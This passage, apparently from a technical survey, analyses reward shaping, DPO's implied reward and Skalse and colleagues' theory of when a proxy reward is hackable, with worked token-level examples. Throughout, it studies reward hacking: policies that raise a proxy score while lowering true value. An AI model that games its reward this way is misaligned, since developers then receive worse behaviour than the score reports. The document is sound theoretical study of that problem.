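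A Markov reward can partly express aversion to risk. Skalse and Abate give the example of preferring a reliable return of 5 to an even chance of 11 or 0, which averages 5.5. Economists represent this preference by a concave function of the return, such as its square root. Skalse and Abate prove that a Markov reward can't produce such a function over all endless sequences of states and actions when γ is at least 0.5, but they note that this result fails for trees, where the return can be transformed in any way. Taking the square root of the return gives the reliable response a score of about 2.24 and the gamble an average of about 1.66.

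They give this exception little weight because building the new reward would require detailed knowledge of the environment, and the reward might not work in another one. This objection is reasonable for a robot, but it is much weaker for ordinary text generation because the environment only appends tokens and the designer only has to transform the final score.

But some kinds of risk aversion depend on the whole distribution of scores. Suppose aa scores 1 and bb scores 0, and the designer subtracts three times the variance from the average score. An equal mixture of the two then gets 0.5 − 0.75 = −0.25, which is lower than either response gets alone. No reward in the tree or the bandit produces this ranking.

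### The reward that a model implies

Fine-tuning usually penalises the model for moving away from the reference model. With a penalty of strength β, the objective is the expected value of

r(x, y) − β log(π(y | x) ÷ π_ref(y | x)),

and the best policy gives each response a probability proportional to π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β). Suppose the reference model gives each of the four responses probability 1/4, the scores are again 1, 3, 1 and 1, and β is 1/ln 2, so that exp(r/β) is simply 2ʳ. The weights are then 2, 8, 2 and 2, and the best policy writes ab with probability 4/7 and each of the others with probability 1/7.

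Rafailov and colleagues derive this policy token by token. Their *soft Q-function* Q*(s, a) is the reward for the token a, plus β log π_ref(a | s), plus the value V* of the next prefix. The value is zero for a finished response. For any other prefix,

V*(s) = β log Σ exp(Q*(s, a)/β),

where the sum runs over the possible next tokens. It is a smoothed version of the highest Q-value. The best policy is

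π*(a | s) = exp((Q*(s, a) − V*(s))/β).

We can calculate every Q-value from the rewards by starting at the last tokens and working backwards, and we can recover the rewards from the Q-values by subtracting the other terms. Rafailov and colleagues had to prove this one-to-one correspondence without discounting. Their proof relies on text never returning to an earlier prefix. They extend the result to image generators that remove noise in a fixed number of steps. The state there includes the step number, so no state can recur either.

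Combining the two formulas gives

β log(π*(a | s) ÷ π_ref(a | s)) = r(s, a) + V*(s′) − V*(s).

The right-hand side is the original reward, shaped with V* as the potential. When we add it up over a response, the intermediate values cancel and leave the total reward minus V*(x), the value at the prompt. In the example V*(x) is log₂ 3.5, or about 1.81. The sums are therefore 1.19 for ab and −0.81 for each of the others, so the difference is still 2.

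The preference formula depends only on differences in reward between responses to the same prompt, so V*(x) cancels. This leaves a formula for the annotators' preferences in terms of the model and the reference model, and DPO fits this formula to the comparisons. In the original bandit derivation, the term that cancels is β log Z(x), where Z(x) makes the response probabilities add up to 1. This term equals V*(x), so both derivations give the same loss.

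The correspondence is between rewards and Q-values, not policies. The example has six Q-values, but its policy has only three free probabilities, one at the prompt, one at a and one at b. Adding the same number to both Q-values at any of these places doesn't change the policy. Rafailov and colleagues identify the three added numbers with a potential, so a policy determines its reward only up to shaping.

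This ambiguity can cause unwanted changes to the model during training. Clavier and colleagues treat a language model's raw outputs, or *logits*, as Q-values. If every reward is zero, the reference model is already optimal and training should not change it. But a direct version of their loss still changes the logits, because the arbitrary amounts added to the reference model's logits don't fit the equations for Q-values. They use shaping to remove this mismatch. Wiewiora had earlier proved the general result, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, that a learner with shaping makes the same updates as one without it whose initial Q-values include the potential.

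Rafailov and colleagues also conclude that any language model is optimal for some reward. This is true, but it is little evidence that the model is any good. Any model is optimal, under a penalty of weight β for departing from the reference model, if the reward is β times the log-ratio of its probabilities to the reference model's. The current model of the four-response example, which writes ba with probability 0.1 and the others with 0.3 each, is optimal for a reward of about −1.32 for ba and 0.26 for the rest. This calculation doesn't use the true reward, which is 1 for aa alone. A different reference model or a different β would give a different reward. Without the penalty, a model that gives every response a nonzero probability can be optimal only if all responses have the same reward.

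The log-ratios of individual tokens are also easy to overinterpret. Rafailov and colleagues used DPO to train a 2.8-billion-parameter model on summaries of Reddit posts. In a correct summary of a job offer, they then changed the salary from 38k to 250k and "entry level" to "management". The altered words stood out in the token log-ratios, which they present as a qualitative sign that DPO can assign credit to tokens. However, the annotators had only compared whole summaries, and those comparisons constrain only the total log-ratios. The division among tokens comes from using V* as the potential, and infinitely many other divisions would fit the same comparisons.

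### Dividing one score among many tokens

A single score at the end of a long response gives PPO little information about which tokens mattered. *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chan, Sun and colleagues, 2024) divides the score among the tokens using the reward model's *attention weights*, which measure how much the network draws on each token when it computes the score. The method averages the last layer's weights, rescales them to add up to 1 over the response, and gives each token its share of the score. The paper reports faster and more stable training and, in some practical cases, better final policies.

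They also argue that the method preserves the optimal policy because it is a form of potential-based shaping. The conclusion is right for the versions below, but the argument has a gap. Their potential at a prefix is the final score times the total attention weight on the tokens so far, and both depend on how the response ends. Suppose *ab* scores 3 with a third of the attention on its first token, while *aa* scores 1 with the attention divided equally. The potential after the first *a* is then 1 if *b* follows and 0.5 if *a* follows, so it isn't a function of the prefix.

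A simpler way to prove that the ranking of policies stays the same is to compare each response's total reward before and after the change. In one version, Chan and colleagues add the shares to the original score, which doubles every total. In another, they take a weighted average of the two rewards, which leaves every total unchanged. The same check works for any method that divides a score among tokens. For example, *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) describes RED, which estimates each token's contribution from the reward model's internal activations. The ranking stays the same if the contributions add up to the original score, or to a fixed positive multiple of it. *What Makes a Social Agent's Interactions Effective?* (2026) ensures that the credits for the turns of a conversation add up to the final score by assigning the last turn that score minus all earlier credit.

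### Constant rewards, discounts and length

Suppose every token earns the same reward c. In an endless process with a discount below 1, the setting of Skalse and colleagues' theorems on hackability, every policy earns c/(1 − γ), so the reward is trivial. It is also trivial in the four-response example, where every response earns 2c. But if a model can choose when to stop, the same reward becomes a bonus for length. At 0.1 per token, a 100-token answer earns 10 and a 10-token answer earns 1.

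Shaping explains the difference. In the endless process, a constant reward of c is the same as shaping with a potential of −c/(1 − γ) in every state. When a response ends, its potential must be zero, so this constant potential isn't allowed. The bandit has the same length bonus if the designer scores each response by adding up its token rewards. A constant reward *per response* doesn't change which policy is best in either description, but a constant reward per token can, so a theorem that treats constant rewards as trivial may not hold for token rewards.

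Discounting also makes the return depend on length, which can change how responses rank even when the whole score comes at the last token. At γ = 0.99, a two-token response that scores 1 has a return of 0.99, while an 11-token response that scores 1.05 has a return of about 0.95. For negative scores the effect is reversed, and the model can increase its return by writing more.

If the designer spreads the reward over the tokens, discounting can change the ranking even when all responses have the same length. With γ = 0.5, the original token rewards in the example give returns of 1 for aa, 2 for ab and 0.5 each for ba and bb. The response aa ranks above ba, although both have an undiscounted total of 1. They would stay tied if each response received its total at the last token.

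## Hackability when the model may mix responses

Developers train on a proxy because they expect that raising it will also raise the true reward. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) gives this as the premise of the usual method, with both rewards averaged over prompts and sampled responses. Skalse and colleagues ask when the premise can fail. They call two rewards R₁ and R₂ *hackable* on a set of policies if the set contains policies π and π′ with

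J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′),

where J₁ and J₂ are the expected returns under the two rewards. Otherwise the pair is *unhackable*. The definition permits ties, so an unhackable proxy may be indifferent between two policies that the true reward separates.

Skalse and colleagues left the optimum and the training algorithm out of their definition of hackability because reinforcement learning often stops short of the optimum and sometimes jumps to new behaviour without warning. They cite a simulated running robot that learned to cartwheel and exceeded all earlier results by so much that it broke the simulator. A guarantee about every pair of policies would hold however training proceeded.

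Because ties are allowed, it seems that a proxy could be simpler than the true reward and still be safe. *Defining and Characterising Reward Hacking*, a later summary by one of the paper's authors, illustrates this relation with two ordinary functions: tanh, which rises everywhere, and ReLU, which replaces every negative number with 0. ReLU treats all negative numbers as tied, but it never puts two numbers in the opposite order from tanh.

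Rewards are different because returns are linear in the occupancy measure. Skalse and colleagues prove in their Theorem 1 that if two rewards are unhackable on a set of policies that contains an open set, then the rewards are equivalent or at least one of them is trivial. A set is *open* if, for each policy in it, it also contains every policy with nearly the same action probabilities. The policies that give every action a positive probability form an open set, so the theorem applies to the set of all policies.

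### Why the same ranking of responses is not enough

Suppose the true scores in the four-response model are 10 for aa, 6 for ab and 0 for ba and bb, while the proxy gives 10, 9, 0 and 0. The two rewards put the responses in the same order. They still disagree about these two policies:

| Policy | True return | Proxy return |
|---|---|---|
| Always ab | 6 | 9 |
| aa with probability 0.8, ba with probability 0.2 | 8 | 8 |

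Comparing a guaranteed middling response with a gamble between the best and the worst requires knowing the gaps between their scores as well as their order. Reward models can easily get these gaps wrong. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) describes three responses where the second is much better than the first and the third is only marginally better than the second, but the reward model scores the two improvements as equal.

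For a single prompt, the general proof works the same way as the example. Let R₁ and R₂ be unhackable and non-trivial. Then some response is best under both. To find it, take the responses with the highest R₁ score and pick one with the highest R₂ score. If any other response had a higher R₂ score, it would have a lower R₁ score, and the two policies that always write one of these responses would make the pair hackable. The same reasoning gives a response that is worst under both.

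Now let π_λ write the best response with probability λ and the worst one otherwise. As λ goes from 0 to 1, both returns rise linearly from their lowest value to their highest. Any policy π therefore has the same R₁ return as π_α for exactly one α, and the same R₂ return as π_β for exactly one β. If α and β differed, a mixture with λ halfway between them would have a higher return than π under one reward and a lower return under the other. If the rewards are unhackable, α therefore equals β for every policy, so one return is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant, and the rewards are equivalent. In the example, always writing ab has α = 0.6 and β = 0.9, so the two rewards rank this policy and π_λ in opposite orders for any λ between these values. With several prompts, the same proof starts from a best and a worst policy instead of a best and a worst response.

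Skalse and colleagues give this argument too, but only for policies that may depend on the past, since following a mixture of two policies in a general MDP may require remembering which one was chosen. For stationary policies, they prove a harder lemma, that an open set of policies corresponds, one to one and continuously in both directions, to an open set of occupancy measures. The proof uses invariance of domain, a theorem of topology.

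The lemma is unnecessary for language generation, because in both descriptions some ordinary policy behaves exactly like the mixture. The mixture in the table writes *a* first with probability 0.8 and then always writes *a*. The short proof also works for undiscounted episodes that end, which the published proof doesn't directly cover.

### Near-optimal and nearly deterministic policies

Theorem 1 shows that two rewards cannot disagree only about very bad policies, which competent training should not produce. For text, there is again a short proof. If the rewards rank two policies in opposite order, the change in response probabilities from one policy to the other raises one return and lowers the other. Returns are linear in these probabilities, so a small enough multiple of that change, added to any policy that gives every response a positive probability, also raises one return and lowers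 the other.

Going from "always ab" to the mixture in the table changes the probability of aa by +0.8, of ab by −1 and of ba by +0.2. If we add a tenth of each change to a model that writes all four responses equally often, the probabilities become 0.33 for aa, 0.15 for ab, 0.27 for ba and 0.25 for bb. The true return rises from 4 to 4.2 and the proxy return falls from 4.75 to 4.65. A small change in these response probabilities is also a small change in the token probabilities, so the argument holds for both the token-level MDP and the contextual bandit.

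Skalse and colleagues apply the theorem to two smaller sets. One contains the policies whose return is within some ε > 0 of the best possible. The other contains the policies that, in every state, give some action a probability of at least δ, where δ is below 1. Both contain open sets, however small ε is and however close δ is to 1. In the example, one model might write aa with probability 0.95 and ab with probability 0.05, for a true return of 9.8 and a proxy return of 9.95. Another might write aa with probability 0.99 and ba with probability 0.01, for a true return and a proxy return of 9.9. Both models are nearly optimal and nearly deterministic, but the first has the higher proxy return and the second has the higher true return.

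A model can be nearly deterministic in the token-level MDP but far from deterministic in the contextual bandit. For example, if it gives its most likely token a probability of 0.99 at every step, it produces the thousand-token response made of those tokens with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00004. The corollary applies under either meaning of "nearly deterministic".

The later summary adds that the set of policies close enough to a given base policy also contains an open set. Keeping the model near its reference model therefore can't make a pair unhackable, although it can limit the harm the disagreement does.

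Forbidding some responses can make a pair of rewards unhackable. Suppose a filter blocks ab. The policies that never write ab don't contain an open set, because policies near them in the full space may write ab occasionally. The two rewards agree exactly on the three remaining responses, so they are equivalent on the policies that never write ab. If the filter blocked bb instead, the mixing proof would still apply to aa, ab and ba, and the pair would remain hackable.

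### Two prompts with different stakes

With a single prompt and only two possible responses, any proxy that scores the better response higher is equivalent to the true reward, so the spacing between its scores can't make it hackable. Spacing can make a proxy hackable again once there is a second prompt.

Suppose two prompts are equally frequent and each has one good and one bad answer. The true reward is 1 for a good answer to either prompt. The proxy reward is 1 for a good answer to the first prompt and 3 for a good answer to the second. Bad answers score 0 on both rewards. If the model gives the good answer with probability p₁ on the first prompt and p₂ on the second, its true return is (p₁ + p₂)/2 and its proxy return is (p₁ + 3p₂)/2.

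| Chance of a good answer to each prompt | True return | Proxy return |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0 and 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

The pair of rewards is hackable, although the two are equivalent on each prompt alone and the best policy under either is to answer both prompts well.

Preference data can easily produce such a proxy. Under the standard preference formula, a score gap of 1 means annotators choose the better answer about 73% of the time, and a gap of 3 means about 95%. The proxy in the example would therefore fit the choices of annotators who find the second comparison easier, even if the two prompts matter equally. The score gap reflects how reliably people can tell two answers apart, which may have little to do with how much the difference matters.

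Rescaling the scores can create the same mismatch. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* warns that any non-linear transformation is sensitive to the constant that comparisons leave undetermined for each prompt. For example, the log-sigmoid transformation replaces a score r with −log(1 + e⁻ʳ). If one prompt's answers score 0 and 1 and another's score 5 and 6, both gaps are 1. The transformation shrinks them to about 0.38 and 0.004, so the first prompt counts about 90 times as much as the second.

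Whether the two-prompt proxy does damage depends on the model. If the model can improve on each prompt separately, training on the proxy raises both probabilities and reaches the policy that the designer wanted. But if improving on one prompt makes the model worse on the other, it may only be able to move along the straight line between the two policies in the table. Training on the proxy then takes it to the second policy and halves the true return. The proxy counts as hackable in both cases, because the definition requires only that the set contain two policies where switching from one to the other raises the proxy return and lowers the true return.

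### A trillion parameters and no volume

Theorem 1 requires a set of policies with some volume, and the policies a real language model can represent may have none. With 50,000 tokens there are about 10⁴⁷ responses of exactly ten tokens, so the simplex of all policies for one prompt has about 10⁴⁷ dimensions. The tree has the same number of free token probabilities. A model with 10¹² parameters can vary in at most 10¹² independent directions, so the policies it can represent form something like a thin sheet in a much larger space.

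Counting parameters isn't quite a proof, because a continuous curve can fill a solid cube if it is irregular enough, though a smooth curve cannot. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025) proves that the internal representations of Transformers with common smooth activation functions are real-analytic in their parameters, which is a very strong form of smoothness. The final conversion into token probabilities preserves this property. The reachable policies therefore have zero volume and so contain no open set, which means Theorem 1 doesn't apply to them.

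This conclusion follows from the count even when responses are quite short. There are 2.5 billion two-token responses, which is fewer than the model's parameters, but 125 trillion three-token responses, which is more. Even if every response is a single token, slightly more than 20 million prompts are enough, because each prompt adds 49,999 dimensions.

A model without volume can still be flexible about individual responses. Language models compute their token probabilities from a list of internal numbers much shorter than the vocabulary, which confines the log-probabilities at any prefix to a low-dimensional space. *Lost in Backpropagation* (2026) calls this constraint weaker than it might appear, because a model with as few as two internal numbers can still give the most likely next token its correct probability to any desired precision. The constraint limits which combinations of probabilities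 the model can produce.

Non-trivial unhackable pairs can exist on a policy set without volume. Adapting an example from Skalse and colleagues, suppose a model can either always write aa or write any mixture of ab and ba. Let the true reward be 10 for aa, 6 for ab and 0 for ba, and let the proxy give 10 to aa and 0 to the others. The proxy ranks "always aa" first and all the mixtures equal, so it never contradicts the true reward. Yet the proxy is neither trivial nor equivalent to the true reward.

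### Small steps that raise one return and lower the other

A real network can be adjusted in many directions at once, which is usually enough to restore hackability. Suppose a model can't see its first token when it chooses its second. It writes *a* as the first token with probability p and as the second with probability q. Its policies form a two-dimensional surface in the three-dimensional simplex, so they have no volume. Let the true reward be 1 for *aa* and 0 otherwise, and let the proxy reward be the number of times *a* appears. The true return is then pq, and the proxy return is p + q.

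If the model's design forces p and q to be equal, the true return is p² and the proxy return is 2p. Both increase with p, so the rewards are equivalent for this model, even though the pair is hackable on the set of all policies. If p and q can vary separately, moving from p = 0.8 and q = 0.2 to p = 0.7 and q = 0.25 raises the true return from 0.16 to 0.175 and lowers the proxy return from 1 to 0.95. The extra parameter makes the pair hackable, even though the model's set of policies still has no volume.

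The gradient of a return with respect to the parameters points in the direction in which the return rises fastest. In general, two rewards are hackable if, at some setting of the parameters, the gradients of their returns are both nonzero and point in different directions. Let g₁ and g₂ be these gradients rescaled to length 1, and let φ be the angle between them. A small step in the direction g₁ − g₂ changes the first return in proportion to 1 − cos φ and the second in proportion to cos φ − 1. Because φ is not zero, the step raises the first return and lowers the second, so the two rewards rank the policies before and after the step in opposite order.

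The proxy and true reward can be unhackable only if, wherever the gradients of their expected returns are both nonzero, one gradient is a positive multiple of the other. With one parameter, this only requires the two returns to rise and fall together, but with 10¹² parameters, the ratio of the two derivatives at each such point must be the same for every parameter. We have little reason to expect a learned proxy to satisfy this. The condition is the same whether we describe generation as a token-level MDP or a contextual bandit, because each return is the same function of the parameters in both.

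*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) develops the same idea for action probabilities. Its main subject is an agent that plans with a faulty model of its environment and may therefore prefer the worse of two policies. There the reward stays fixed and the transition rule is wrong, so the return is no longer linear in the thing that varies, and the proof by Skalse and colleagues doesn't carry over. The paper instead works directly with the returns as functions of the policy, using two lemmas:

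- If some direction raises one return and lowers the other at a policy in an open set, the set contains two policies that the returns rank in opposite order.
- If the gradients are positively proportional wherever both are nonzero on an open set, and neither return is constant, the two returns rank all policies alike.

Together they cover every case, and Theorem 1 of Skalse and colleagues follows as a special case. The proofs rely on the return being a ratio of polynomials in the action probabilities. In a token tree with no discount, the return is a polynomial because each response's probability is a product of token probabilities.

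The first lemma carries over to the parameters of a network because its proof needs only smoothness and room to take a small step each way. The second lemma doesn't carry over because it depends on the shape of the full set of policies. Suppose a model has only one parameter. As it increases, the true return falls from 5 to 0 and then rises to 6, while the proxy return falls from 5 to 0 and then rises to 4, both turning at the same point. Every small step moves both returns in the same direction, but the two rewards rank the end points in opposite order. Checking gradients can therefore prove that a pair of rewards is hackable for a given network, but not that it is unhackable.

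Training also won't necessarily take a harmful step just because one exists. To first order, gradient ascent on the proxy lowers the true return only if the angle between the two gradients is above 90°, whereas the pair is hackable at any angle above zero. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) proposes a way to estimate the effect of a step without computing gradients. The method multiplies each response's advantage under the proxy by its advantage under the true reward, then averages the products over responses and prompts. If the average is positive, training on the proxy should also raise the true reward, under the paper's simplifying assumptions.

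The proxy from the beginning gives 1 to aa and 2 to bb, although only aa deserves a reward. Under the current model, the average product of the true and proxy advantages is 0.03. A small step that changes each response's probability in proportion to the product of its current probability and its proxy advantage therefore increases the true return slightly. Yet the best policy for this proxy always writes bb and has a true return of 0. For this pair of rewards, the average product equals the probability of aa times (1 − the proxy return), so it turns negative once the proxy return passes 1. If training keeps taking such steps, the true return rises from 0.300 to about 0.302 and then falls to 0.

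### How strict the definition is

The definition by Skalse and colleagues classifies that proxy and the one with scores 10, 9, 0 and 0 the same way, although training on one ends in failure and training on the other ends with the best response. Skalse and colleagues call their own definition "arguably too strict", and *Correlated Proxies* rejects it as too restrictive and proposes one based on correlation instead.

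Skalse and colleagues' main reservation about the definition of hackability is that it is symmetric. A pair of reward functions is hackable if one policy has a higher proxy return but a lower true return than another, and the definition treats the two policies alike. But a complicated policy with a very high true return and a low proxy return is not a great worry, because training on the proxy is unlikely to find it. They give the example of an agent that learns to wash dishes and is very unlikely to solve climate change along the way. *Simple* policies with a high true return and a low proxy return are more worrying, because training may reach one early, leading developers to trust the proxy, and then continue to policies with a higher proxy return and a lower true return.

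They suggest weighting disagreements by how likely training is to reach the policies involved. This would separate the two versions of the two-prompt example, but it requires a theory of which policies training reaches, and the original definition was designed to avoid needing one.

They also suggest ignoring disagreements in which the true return falls by less than some ε. The two nearly optimal models above differ by only 0.1 in true return, so a modest ε would exclude their disagreement. The loss is larger in the first example, where a model that writes aa with probability just under 0.9 and ba otherwise has a proxy return just under 9. Switching to "always ab" would improve the proxy slightly while lowering the true return by almost 3 points out of 10.

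*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* defines a tolerance for its own problem that requires both returns to disagree by more than ε. This works well there because both returns use the same reward, and so the same units. A learned proxy shares no natural units with the true reward, and doubling all its scores would change the result without changing any ranking. A tolerance on the true return alone makes more sense for reward hacking.

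A tolerance still doesn't show whether the worse policy does harm. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue that theory usually compares an agent with the best possible one, so it can't distinguish a disappointing result from a disastrous one. They propose two other reference points. The *baseline value* is the return if nobody deploys the agent, and the *orthogonal value* is the return of a course of events unrelated to what the designer wants. Performance is catastrophic to degree η if it falls at least a fraction η of the way from the baseline value to the orthogonal value. In their grid example, the two values are about 7.8 and 0, so a return of 3.9 or less is catastrophic to degree one half.

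In the two-prompt example, suppose that people without the model would find a good answer to each question 10% of the time, for a baseline value of 0.1. The two oppositely ranked policies earn 0.5 and 0.25, so both help. Choosing the worse one loses more than half of the benefit but causes no harm relative to the baseline. If the baseline were 0.4, hackability would be the same, but choosing the worse policy would leave people worse off than if they had no model.

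Skalse and colleagues still conclude from the theorem that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable, so developers should use them to train a policy in a controlled setting and then validate the policy before deploying it. They also doubt that a reward for a narrow task can be safe by leaving broader values out. A checker that gives 1 to any correct answer and 0 to any wrong one does not measure clarity. If the true reward is 10 for a clear correct answer, 6 for a confusing correct one and 0 for a wrong one, a model that is always correct but confusing averages 6. A model that is clear and correct 80% of the time and wrong otherwise averages 8, but the checker scores it lower, at 0.8 against 1.

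## Hackability when each prompt gets one fixed response

A checker that gives every correct answer the same score can undervalue a model that is usually clear and correct but sometimes wrong. On a single question, this mistake can happen only if a model's answer varies. *Greedy decoding* removes that variation by always appending the most probable next token, so each prompt gets one fixed response.

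When each prompt gets one fixed response, the set of possible policies is finite. In the four-response example, it consists of the tree's eight deterministic policies, which produce only four different responses. A finite set contains no open set, so Theorem 1 no longer rules out an unhackable proxy that differs from the true reward.

"Greedy" means different things in the token-level MDP and the contextual bandit. Suppose a model writes two tokens, each *a* or *b*. It starts with *a* with probability 0.6, and then either token is equally likely. If it starts with *b*, it writes another *b* with probability 0.9. Greedy decoding picks the most probable token at each step, so it starts with *a* and produces *aa* or *ab*, which have probability 0.3 each. A greedy policy in the bandit picks the most probable whole response, which is *bb* at 0.36. Both rules give each prompt one fixed response,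 so the same theorems apply.

### A partner for every reward

Skalse and colleagues prove in Theorem 2 that if a finite set of policies contains at least two with different occupancy measures, then for every reward R₁ there is a non-trivial reward R₂ that is unhackable with R₁ but not equivalent to it.

The guarantee fails when there are only two responses. Suppose a filter allows only aa and bb, and the true reward scores aa higher. A non-trivial proxy must score them differently. If it scores aa higher, it is equivalent to the true reward, and if it scores bb higher, the proxy and the true reward are a hackable pair.

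*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* points out this problem and adds the missing condition: the policies' occupancy measures must not all lie on one line. Three policies can also violate this condition, for example "always aa", "always bb" and an equal mixture of them. The mixture's return is always the average of the other two, so it ranks between them under every non-trivial reward. Policies that give each prompt one fixed response correspond to corners of the polytope, and no three corners lie on a line. The condition therefore holds under greedy decoding whenever there are at least three policies that behave differently.

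The original proof follows a continuous path through the space of rewards from R₁ to −R₁. Every strict preference has reversed by the end, so each must pass through a tie along the path. The first reward with a new tie has not yet reversed any preference, and it can serve as R₂ unless it is trivial. The path must therefore avoid trivial rewards. With two responses, the rewards form a plane, and the trivial ones form the line where both scores are equal. R₁ and −R₁ lie on opposite sides of this line, so every path between them crosses it. With three responses, the trivial rewards still form a line, but the space has three dimensions, so a path can go around it.

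For a single prompt, we can find R₂ without this argument. Two rewards are unhackable exactly when they never rank two responses in strictly opposite order, and we can choose each response's score separately. If the true reward has three or more distinct scores, the proxy can merge two neighbouring scores. If it has two distinct scores and there are at least three responses, some responses share a score, and the proxy can separate them. For example, proxy scores of 1, 0.5, 0 and 0 never reverse the order given by true scores of 1, 0, 0 and 0. If the true reward is trivial, any non-trivial proxy works.

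In a general MDP, we cannot choose each policy's return independently. Skalse and colleagues examine a process with two states and two actions, in which the action determines the next state. Rewards can produce only 12 of the 24 strict orderings of its four deterministic policies. In each of those 12, a reward can tie only two of the three neighbouring pairs without becoming trivial. With four responses to one prompt, all 24 orderings are possible, and a reward can tie any neighbouring pair.

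### Merging scores

Skalse and colleagues call R₂ a *simplification* of R₁ if it keeps all of R₁'s ties, reverses none of its strict preferences, and turns at least one of those preferences into a tie. This is stricter than unhackability, which also allows R₂ to break R₁'s ties.

For a single prompt, a non-trivial simplification exists exactly when the responses have at least three distinct true scores. Merging two neighbouring scores then leaves at least two distinct scores. A pass/fail reward has no non-trivial simplification, because merging its only two scores makes it trivial.

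Theorem 3 gives a test for any finite set of policies. We group the policies by their return under R₁ and take the differences between occupancy measures within each group. A non-trivial simplification exists if and only if the number of independent differences is at least two less than the dimension of the whole set of occupancy measures. Policies that tie under R₁ must also tie under the proxy, so each independent difference puts one constraint on the proxy. At least two degrees of freedom must remain after these constraints, because one only rescales R₁.

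The test is correct only if "dimension" means the dimension of the simplex, which is n − 1 for n responses. If the responses have k distinct scores, there are n − k independent differences between responses with equal scores. Skalse and colleagues define dimension as the number of linearly independent vectors, which is n here. The condition is then n − k ≤ n − 2, or k ≥ 2, and the theorem wrongly implies that every pass/fail reward can be simplified. Using n − 1 gives the correct condition, k ≥ 3. Their proof also requires n − 1, because it assumes that only the zero vector represents a trivial reward.

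Corollary 3 has the same problem. It states that a non-trivial simplification exists whenever there are at least two policies and all their returns differ. But with exactly two policies, the only simplification is a tie between them, which is trivial. The 2026 correction covers only Theorem 2, but the corollary also requires occupancy measures that do not all lie on one line.

Suppose the true scores are 10 for aa, 1 for ab and 0 for ba and bb, and a designer lowers the 10 to 1. The proxy scores 1, 1, 0 and 0 are a simplification if each model always gives the same response. Once models may mix responses, the pair is hackable:

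| Policy | True return | Proxy return |
|---|---|---|
| Always ab | 1 | 1 |
| aa or ba with probability 0.5 each | 5 | 0.5 |

Even with fixed responses, an unhackable proxy can lead to a poor result. This proxy gives aa and ab the same reward, so training may settle on ab and miss nine tenths of the available true reward. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the general problem with pass/fail rewards. A model that always repeats one valid response earns the same maximum reward as one that spreads its probability over all valid responses, and the basic training algorithm REINFORCE has no mechanism for favoring either.

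### When the rooms are prompts

Skalse and colleagues also consider a robot that can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The return is the sum of the cleaned rooms' values. They describe this as a bandit with eight actions, one for each combination. We can also read it as a contextual bandit with three equally frequent prompts, where each room corresponds to a prompt and cleaning it means giving a good answer. The expected return is then the robot's return divided by three, which leaves the ranking of the combinations unchanged.

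Let the proxy value every room at 1. If the true values are 1, 1.5 and 2, the proxy is safe, because any two rooms are worth more than any single room. If the kitchen is worth 3, the proxy is hackable:

| Rooms cleaned | Proxy | True, kitchen worth 2 | True, kitchen worth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Attic and bedroom | 2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

In both versions, the proxy and the true reward agree on each prompt separately. But as in the earlier two-prompt example, a policy can gain on one prompt and lose on another, so the sizes of the gains and losses matter. Prompt frequencies weight these gains and losses, just as probabilities do in a mixture of responses.

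A change in traffic can therefore make a safe proxy hackable. If the true values stay at 1, 1.5 and 2, but the attic and bedroom prompts each make up 30% of the traffic and the kitchen prompt 40%, answering only the kitchen prompt well earns a true return of 0.8, while answering only the other two well earns 0.75. The corresponding proxy returns are 0.4 and 0.6, so the order is reversed even though neither reward function has changed.

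A proxy that leaves out rooms can also be either hackable or unhackable. If cleaning each room is truly worth 1, a proxy that ignores only the kitchen is unhackable. It is not a simplification, because it gives more reward for cleaning the attic than for cleaning the kitchen, which are truly worth the same. A proxy that ignores both the bedroom and the kitchen is hackable, because it gives more reward for cleaning only the attic than for cleaning the other two rooms, which are truly worth more together.

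*Defining and Characterising Reward Hacking* calls the result about finite sets "unlikely to be very helpful in practice", because R₂ may be only a slightly perturbed version of R₁. That judgment is too pessimistic for a single prompt, where a pass/fail proxy can be safe even if the true scores vary widely, but it is more convincing for many prompts. Suppose there are 1,000 equally frequent prompts, a good answer is worth 1 on half of them and slightly more on the other half, and the proxy gives all good answers the same score. The proxy then scores 500 of the less valuable good answers above 499 of the more valuable ones, so it is safe only if the 499 are not worth more in total. This means the more valuable answers can be worth at most 1/499, or about 0.2%, more than the others.

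### Comparing only two policies

Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, apply the definition of hackability to a set of just two policies, the trained policy and a reference policy. They learn a correction to add to a proxy reward written by a person. In each round, they train a policy on the corrected reward, collect preferences between its episodes and the reference policy's, and update the correction. They prove that, under strong assumptions, the corrected reward and the true reward are unhackable on this set once the trained policy stops changing between rounds.

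The trained policy is optimal for the corrected reward, so the reference policy cannot score higher on that reward. The pair is hackable only if the trained policy has a strictly lower true return than the reference policy. The guarantee is therefore that training has not lowered the true return.

This narrower test separates the two earlier proxies that the original definition treats alike. With the current four-response model as the reference, the proxy with scores 10, 9, 0 and 0 passes, because its best policy is also best under the true reward. The proxy that gives 1 to aa and 2 to bb fails, because its best policy has a true return of 0, against 0.3 for the reference. Developers can also run this test by evaluating just two models, without knowing about any other policies.

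The guarantee does not cover policies that further training might reach. In a simulated insulin-dosing task, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained new policies on the corrected reward for much longer than they had during the repair, and true performance eventually declined. The guarantee also does not imply a good policy. In one of their single-step examples with four actions, the method settles on an action that beats the reference but is not the best.

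The proof assumes that preferences are noiseless and reflect how far each episode falls short of the optimum. It also assumes that the method compares every possible episode of the trained policy with every episode of the reference policy, and that the corrected reward fits all these comparisons. Under these assumptions, even the worst episode of the trained policy is at least as good as the best episode of the reference. This is a modest requirement for a single prompt and a greedy reference model, because the trained model only has to match or beat one response. But a reference model that samples its responses usually gives every response some probability, including the best one, so the trained model would have to be optimal.

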